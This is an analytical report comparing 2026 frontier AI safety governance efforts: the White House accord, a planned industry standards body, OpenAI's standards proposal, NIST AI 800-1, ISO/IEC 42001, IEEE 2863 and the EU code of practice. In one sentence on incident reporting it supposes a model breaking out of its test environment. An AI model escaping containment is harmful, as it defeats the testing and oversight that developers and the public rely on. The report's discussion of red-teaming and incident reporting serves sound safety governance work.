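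The order led to talks with companies on voluntary release standards. The *Financial Times* reported in early July that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad. An announcement could supposedly come within a week, but no standards seem to have followed.

By 20 July the administration was considering a larger change, an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order for a body with federal oversight did not win enough support inside the administration.

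The latest published result is an accord dated 29 September between the White House and six companies, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has four points and focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it also covers oversight by company boards.

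This differs from what the July talks covered. A release standard with benchmarks could show that a particular model was not ready, whereas a promise of robust controls leaves that judgment largely to the company. One signatory might give 50 safety staff the power to stop a release, while another appoints a single compliance officer, and both could say they had kept the promise. An independent auditor could expose the difference only with detailed criteria to apply.

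"Morally binding" also means that no regulator can fine a company for breaking the accord itself. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation and adds that other questions about governing advanced AI remain unanswered.

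Small developers, academics and consumer groups seem to have had no formal chance to comment. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", which weakens the usual defence of such a deal, that an elected government represents these groups. However, the talks led Meta and xAI to sign the same document as their main competitors, which the EU's code did not fully achieve.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

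In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

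Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would write rules on pre-release tests, incident reports and how outside auditors qualify. Its enforcement powers were still unclear. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after the White House order stalled.

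#### What the plan leaves out of the FINRA model

FINRA is a private organisation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Like FINRA, the AI body would have industry funding and expertise, but it would lack FINRA's main outside check, a public agency above it. A company that disliked a ruling might also be able to leave. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that such design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator worked.

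#### Balance, openness and appeal

The plan, as reported so far, would not meet the usual tests of a consensus body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably all count as producers, so under IEEE's one-third limit they could not form a balloting group even if two customers joined them.

The companies have also worked mostly in private. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, their talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. They do not appear to have published a draft charter, a way for others to comment, or an appeals process. The body has not launched, so they could still add all three.

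Competitors who jointly decide which products are safe enough to sell can face antitrust claims. A 2004 US law limits the damages a standards body may have to pay, but only if its procedures include openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus.

Competitors are already suspicious of the proposed standards body. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those companies deciding who writes them. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, advised Trump against it.

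Gomez has a point about cost. Suppose a certified audit costs $5 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, but a company with $50 million would spend 10%. If cloud providers or government buyers demanded certification, the smaller company might have to pay or give up those customers.

OpenAI has said that mandatory safety rules should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable models. Applying the new body's standards only to those laboratories would address much of the complaint about cost. It would not solve the problem of balance, because the members would then be writing rules mainly for themselves.

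#### The case for letting the companies go first

Supporters of the plan can point out that the three companies have much of the relevant evidence, and that a private body would let them discuss weaknesses that nobody should publish, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do.

Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the money, because the body would need world-class staff and enough computing power for large tests. Volunteer committees don't have that staff or computing power. An IEEE working group can agree on a good test and still have no way to run it on an unreleased model.

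The argument from speed is that models will advance before a consensus standard is ready. In OpenAI's position statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and says that the company will pursue voluntary standards with or without government support. OpenAI also wants Congress to pass mandatory rules, and says that industry standards would complement them. It endorsed a California bill, AB 1405, that would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. Such a law could bring the auditors that the industry body certifies under some public control.

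This is a good case for starting work quickly, but launching an organisation by early 2027 would not guarantee a tested standard by then. The companies also don't need to keep the final decision in order to move quickly. They could write a first version in months, use it themselves, and offer it to an open committee as a kind of industry zero draft. They would not have to start from nothing, since OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company takes part in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI.

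### OpenAI's proposal for international standards

OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) on 21 September, two days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. The company asked the United States to lead other countries in developing standards for the most advanced models. It was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors.

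The work would run through CAISI, the US government's AI centre, and national industry bodies, and would build on AI safety institutes in ten other countries, including the UK, Japan, India and Kenya. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three possible subjects:

- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research inside a company AI does by itself
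- which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, using common levels of severity

The last of these may be the easiest to agree on. If a model broke out of its test environment, one company might call it a minor bug and another a critical failure, and a government comparing the two reports could draw the wrong conclusion. OpenAI wants the standards to cover incidents both in tests and after release, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026).

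OpenAI says the work should consult open and closed model developers, independent experts and academics, and should not favour any company or country. Being consulted is not the same as having a vote, and OpenAI does not seem to have proposed a way for a country or company to appeal. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law, and the standards themselves would not be licences or approval requirements.

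OpenAI compares its plan with aviation, where countries share technical standards without giving up their authority. But governments vote on international aviation standards, and a country that departs from one is supposed to notify the others. The plan has no obvious equivalent of either rule.

China is also missing from the list of countries whose institutes would form the base. Just before OpenAI published its proposal, American and Chinese officials discussed a dialogue in which each country would tell the other about AI incidents that threatened national security. The two countries would need a similar idea of what counts as a serious incident, and China may be reluctant to use a scale that an American agency and American companies took the lead in writing.

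## Which process gives practices that developers can use

The EU's code of practice currently gives developers the clearest instructions for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. NIST AI 800-1 is more useful on how to test the model. ISO/IEC 42001 and IEEE 2863, which both went through a full consensus process, mainly cover how an organisation should manage its AI work and leave most of the release decision to it. None of the four sets a common limit on acceptable risk.

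Much of the difference is due to scope. ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit a hospital that buys AI as well as a company that builds it, so it had little room for tests of advanced models. A standards committee could write something as specific as the code, and IEEE's P3395 group may still do so.

### Five questions about a practice

A practice is usable if a developer can carry it out and someone else can tell whether they did. Five questions help to check this:

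- Is it clear who must do what, and when?
- Can an outsider test whether the company did it?
- Is there a criterion for stopping?
- Can a small developer afford it and apply it?
- Can someone update it when models or attacks change?

The instruction "Test the model thoroughly before release" fails the first three criteria because it doesn't specify who should do the testing, how an outsider could tell whether it was thorough, or what result would stop the release.

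For comparison, an invented rule might read: "At least 20 working days before release, the head of safety shall give two outside testers access to the model. The company shall not release it if either tester exceeds the limit in Annex B." This rule passes the first three questions, but a small company may not be able to pay two outside testers, and the limit in Annex B will need revision as models improve.

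### One decision in four documents

The table compares what the four documents offer a company that has trained a model and wants to know, before release, whether the model would give serious help to an attacker. ISO and IEEE sell the full texts of their standards, so the ISO column is based on a public summary by the certification body DQS, and the IEEE column is based on the public abstract of IEEE (2026).

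| | NIST AI 800-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE 2863 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for this column | Main text of the second draft | Public descriptions only | Public abstract and keywords only | Full text |
| Type of document | Voluntary guidance | Requirements, with certification available | Recommended practice | Commitments for companies that sign |
| Who acts | The developer, with few specific roles | The organisation and its management | The organisation's governing body | Specific levels of management, including the board |
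| Tests before release | Tests of dangerous abilities, then red-teaming of safeguards | General controls, with no specific test in the summary | Red-teaming appears among the keywords | State-of-the-art tests, normally including outside evaluators |
| When to hold back | When the company cannot manage the risk adequately, by its own tolerance | The company sets its own risk criteria | No criterion in the abstract | When the risk is unacceptable, by the company's own criteria |
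| Evidence for outsiders | Suggested records and public reports | A certificate from an auditor | None mentioned in the abstract | A report to the EU's AI Office, and sometimes a public summary |

#### Who can stop a release

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) divides responsibility for risk among several people. A company satisfies this part of the code if a board committee oversees the process, the executives who run research or products manage the risks, another executive monitors those risks, and an internal auditor or someone similar checks that the arrangement works. The monitoring executive must not run research or products. This separation is useful because a head of product who has promised a launch date has a reason to read an unclear test result favourably.

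In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to plan how they will make release decisions, but it does not suggest who should make them. Its clearest advice on responsibilities is about incidents, which happen after release.

The IEEE committee wrote 2863 for governing bodies. The document offers principles for a board to prioritise, processes for applying them, and case studies on resolving tensions between principles. The case studies might help a board that wants to be open about a model's weaknesses without helping attackers. But according to the abstract, the board "should consider" the processes, so it could apparently reject one after considering it and still follow the recommendation.

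#### How to run the test

AI 800-1 sets out the testing steps in a sensible order. The developer first describes who might misuse the model, which tasks the attack would involve, and which of those the model could help with. The developer then runs quick automated tests, and moves to slower, more precise ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a danger.

A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. It should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If the real task would be too dangerous, the team can attempt a substitute. The substitute should be at least as easy as the real task, so that failing at it is evidence that the team would fail at the real one too.

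The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the first draft gave no specific guidance on how to conduct red-teaming. The second draft has nine recommendations on red-teaming, but they leave out what a developer would most like to know, such as how many testers to hire and how many failed attempts are enough.

The code gives less detail on method but sets firmer requirements for resources. Evaluators must try at least as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as relevant attackers would. For most risks, at least 20 working days is an appropriate time to prepare, run and analyse the tests. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part.

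The rule on outside evaluators has two exceptions. If a company searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can proceed without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them if its model is about as safe as an earlier "safe reference model", or safer. A model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, provided there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The second exception should matter less over time, because the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not add to the risk.

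#### How much risk is too much

The code requires companies to define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must add a safety margin and explain why their levels keep the risk acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, they cannot go ahead until they reduce it.

Each company still chooses its own levels. Suppose a novice has a 4% chance of completing a dangerous task without help and a 12% chance with a new model, even with its safeguards on. One company might refuse to release any model that at least doubles the novice's chance, while another might refuse only if the chance rises at least fivefold. This model triples the chance, so the first company would hold it back and the second would release it. Both companies would have a measurable limit, but only the AI Office would see the full reasoning behind each.

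AI 800-1 gives companies more freedom. If a developer cannot manage the risk adequately, it should "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed", based on its own risk tolerance. NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, also lets users set their own tolerance. It tells organisations to stop development or deployment safely when a risk is unacceptable, but does not explain how to decide when a risk is unacceptable.

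A common limit would make companies much easier to compare, but it would require agreement on how to measure the help a model gives. AI 800-1 describes methods for testing both capabilities and safeguards as immature.

#### Keeping the practice current

To keep up with change, the code requires "state-of-the-art" methods, which it defines as those at the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. If researchers develop a better test next month, companies may have to adopt it without waiting for a new edition of the code. But a small developer may struggle to know which methods qualify, and an auditor and a company could easily disagree about it.

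The code also requires companies to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and, normally, to update the report on their most capable models every six months. They must update it sooner if, for example, a model gains access to new tools that undermine the original case for releasing it.

IEEE 2863 took more than six years, from February 2020 to June 2026, and began almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. The long timeline matters less for a document about boards than it would for a list of tests, because a principle such as accountability changes slowly. According to AI Standards Hub's *Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the project's scope also included auditing and training, which change more slowly than attacks do.

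NIST could revise its guidance faster than any committee, but it has not done so with AI 800-1 or the AI Risk Management Framework. The latest version of AI 800-1 appears to be the second draft, from January 2025. According to AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), the framework was still at version 1.0 in April 2026, more than three years after its release, with a revision pending. NIST did publish a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024.

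### Who uses these documents

#### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

Certificates are the easiest evidence of adoption to count, but good figures for ISO/IEC 42001 are hard to find. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives certificate counts for 16 management standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. It lists about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and about 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard.

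Even counts that look good need careful interpretation. The ISO 9001 count rose 76% in one year, and a change in who reported or how they reported seems a more likely cause than companies rushing to improve their quality management.

Several large AI companies have announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AI CERTs, which sells AI training, names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic. This shows that the standard is practical for companies with large compliance departments. The certificates are weaker evidence of how these companies manage dangerous models, because a certificate covers only the activities within its stated scope. A company could certify its management of a cloud service without an auditor examining how it decides to release a new model.

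The quality of the audit matters too. ISO and IEC did not publish requirements for the bodies that audit and certify against ISO/IEC 42001 until July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Companies had been announcing certificates since late 2024, so the earliest auditors worked without those specific requirements.

#### Frameworks without certificates

NIST does not certify users of its AI Risk Management Framework, so nobody can count them in the same way. Researchers can ask companies in surveys whether they use it, but a "yes" is hard to interpret. A company could say it follows the framework after a year of reorganising its work around the four functions, or after an afternoon of matching its existing policies to them.

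Most leading Western developers have signed the code. METR (2025) published a free template that companies can use to write their own safety frameworks, based mainly on the code's safety chapter and partly on common elements of existing company policies. The template is weak evidence of adoption, but it suggests that the chapter's structure is practical. Georgetown's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure their most advanced models.

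#### The gap between standards and advanced AI

Most AI risk standards date from when AI systems did one job, such as sorting job applications or reading scans. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 mainly address such systems. Risk management normally begins by stating what a product is for. That is difficult for a model that can write both poems and computer programs, and whose abilities change when someone connects it to new tools.

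The difficulty is greater for misuse. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating it are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A committee can require such a list but has few proven methods to recommend for making one.

Standards also conflict over what "risk" means. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A late launch and an attack are both risks to a company's objectives under ISO 31000, so a manager could weigh one against the other, but only the attack counts as a risk under Guide 51. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition, and both the code and AI 800-1 define risk in terms of harm. The European dispute over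 ISO/IEC 42001 was partly about this difference.

Ziosi and colleagues also warn that the safety practices emerging at AI companies may undermine established risk management. New standards therefore should not simply copy what leading companies do.

### Has harm fallen?

Adoption does not prove that a practice works, and there seems to be no study showing that any of these four documents has reduced harm from AI. It is too early to expect one for two of them, because IEEE approved 2863 only in June 2026 and the EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August.

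The closest substitute is expert opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of the experts surveyed, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. Support for reporting incidents and sharing security information was similar, at 70% to 91%. The experts were predicting effects rather than observing them, but their agreement is a good reason to try both measures, and the code includes versions of both.

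Rare disasters are especially hard to study. Suppose that serious AI-assisted attacks happen at random, on average once every ten years. Even if a new standard had no effect, there would be about a 61% chance of going five years without an attack, and supporters could easily mistake this for evidence that the standard worked.

Studying more frequent events would give an earlier answer. Researchers could compare how long skilled testers take to defeat the safeguards of companies that follow a practice and those of similar companies that do not. They could also count incidents and near misses, but the data are poor. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

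The code could help fill this gap. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. If the AI Office published totals by type of incident, researchers could at least see whether the numbers were rising. They would still need to allow for growth in AI use and for companies getting better at noticing incidents.

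### What the law adds

#### In the EU

Harmonised standards carry the most legal weight. A provider of high-risk AI that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption of conformity for its quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 does not give that presumption, and DQS, a certification body, warns that the standard does not by itself confer compliance with the AI Act. The warning is more credible because DQS would have a commercial reason to claim otherwise.

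The code falls in between. A signatory can use it to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not "conclusive evidence", so the AI Office can still find that a company tested a model badly. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that did not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

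Under the code, signatories may also be able to rely on international consensus standards where these cover its provisions. If ISO and IEC agreed on a good method for measuring how much a model helps attackers, companies could start using it under the code without waiting for a harmonised European version.

#### In the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. Each company must describe how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law does not choose among them, so one company could build its framework around NIST's guidance and another around ISO/IEC 42001.

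Under the law, California can seek penalties from a large developer that does not comply with its own published framework. This gives the developer a strong reason to follow the practices it has written down, but may also tempt it to commit to less. For example, it might write "we will consider outside testing", which is much harder to break than "two outside teams will test every major model".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but does not appear to make any particular standard compulsory.

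From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as a first for any US state. An auditor can fairly easily compare a company's records with its published framework, but judging whether the framework is good enough is harder without an outside criterion. A consensus standard could naturally provide one. If no suitable standard exists by 2028, a company with a weak framework could pass its audit by following that framework carefully.

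Free guidance can have legal effect too. No committee voted on NIST's generative AI profile, but Texas's AI law gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows that profile or another recognised risk framework.

### What it costs to read and to apply

NIST's documents, the EU code and METR's template are all free, and METR has put its template in the public domain. A reseller lists the 77-page approved draft of IEEE 2863 at $102. ISO/IEC 42001 costs money, and a company that wants a certificate also has to pay an auditor.

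According to IEEE SA's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children*, anyone with a free account can download selected IEEE standards on AI ethics and governance at no charge. IEEE could remove most of the price difference by adding 2863 to that free selection.

A price of $102 will not stop many developers, but it is a bigger obstacle to outsiders, such as a journalist or a patients' group, who want to check one claim, especially if they need several standards. The argument for free access is even stronger when a standard has legal effect. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in giving two non-profits access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law.

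Following a standard or code costs developers far more than buying the document. Suppose three specialists spend 20 working days testing a model for one of the four risks that the code always requires companies to assess. At $1,000 a day each, that would cost $60,000. Testing for all four risks separately would cost $240,000, not counting computing power and outside evaluators, which is more than 2,000 times the price of IEEE 2863.

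Few small companies will face this cost, because the European Commission expects the safety chapter to matter only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. The code also lets smaller providers give less detail in their reports, assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing.

AI 800-1 has no comparable rules for small developers, though the U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources. This flexibility leaves a company with 20 employees to work out which practices it can safely omit. IEEE 2863 might take less time to apply than either, since a small board can discuss principles in an afternoon, but the board could not learn from discussion alone whether its model was dangerous.

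### When each process works best

The consensus process works best when many organisations need to show one another that they do ordinary things properly. A fifth of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by Estonia's standards body, EVS. Most of them will never train an advanced model. A bank choosing among 30 AI suppliers cannot inspect each one, so a certificate that means roughly the same thing in every country saves a lot of work. That saving depends on competent auditors, a certificate whose scope includes the product the bank is buying, and a subject that stays fairly stable while the committee writes the standard.

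Agency guidance is the better choice when a risk is new and the best evidence is secret or scattered. For example, AI 800-1's four-part description of an attack gives developers a starting point even though nobody has agreed on a standard test. The guidance is free, and developers can use the parts that fit. But it works only if companies want to follow it and the agency maintains it.

A code backed by a regulator suits decisions that a company has a strong commercial reason to get wrong. The company must justify a release to an outsider who can ask for further justification. This is an advantage over both a certificate and a voluntary guide, but only if the AI Office has enough skilled staff to challenge a report and is willing to tell a large company that its limits are too loose. If the office merely files the reports, companies are still assessing themselves, but at greater expense.

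Developers can combine the documents. A company could use the code to decide who must approve a release, AI 800-1 to plan the tests, and ISO/IEC 42001 to organize its records. It would still have to set its own limit on risk, and it should do so before it sees the test results.
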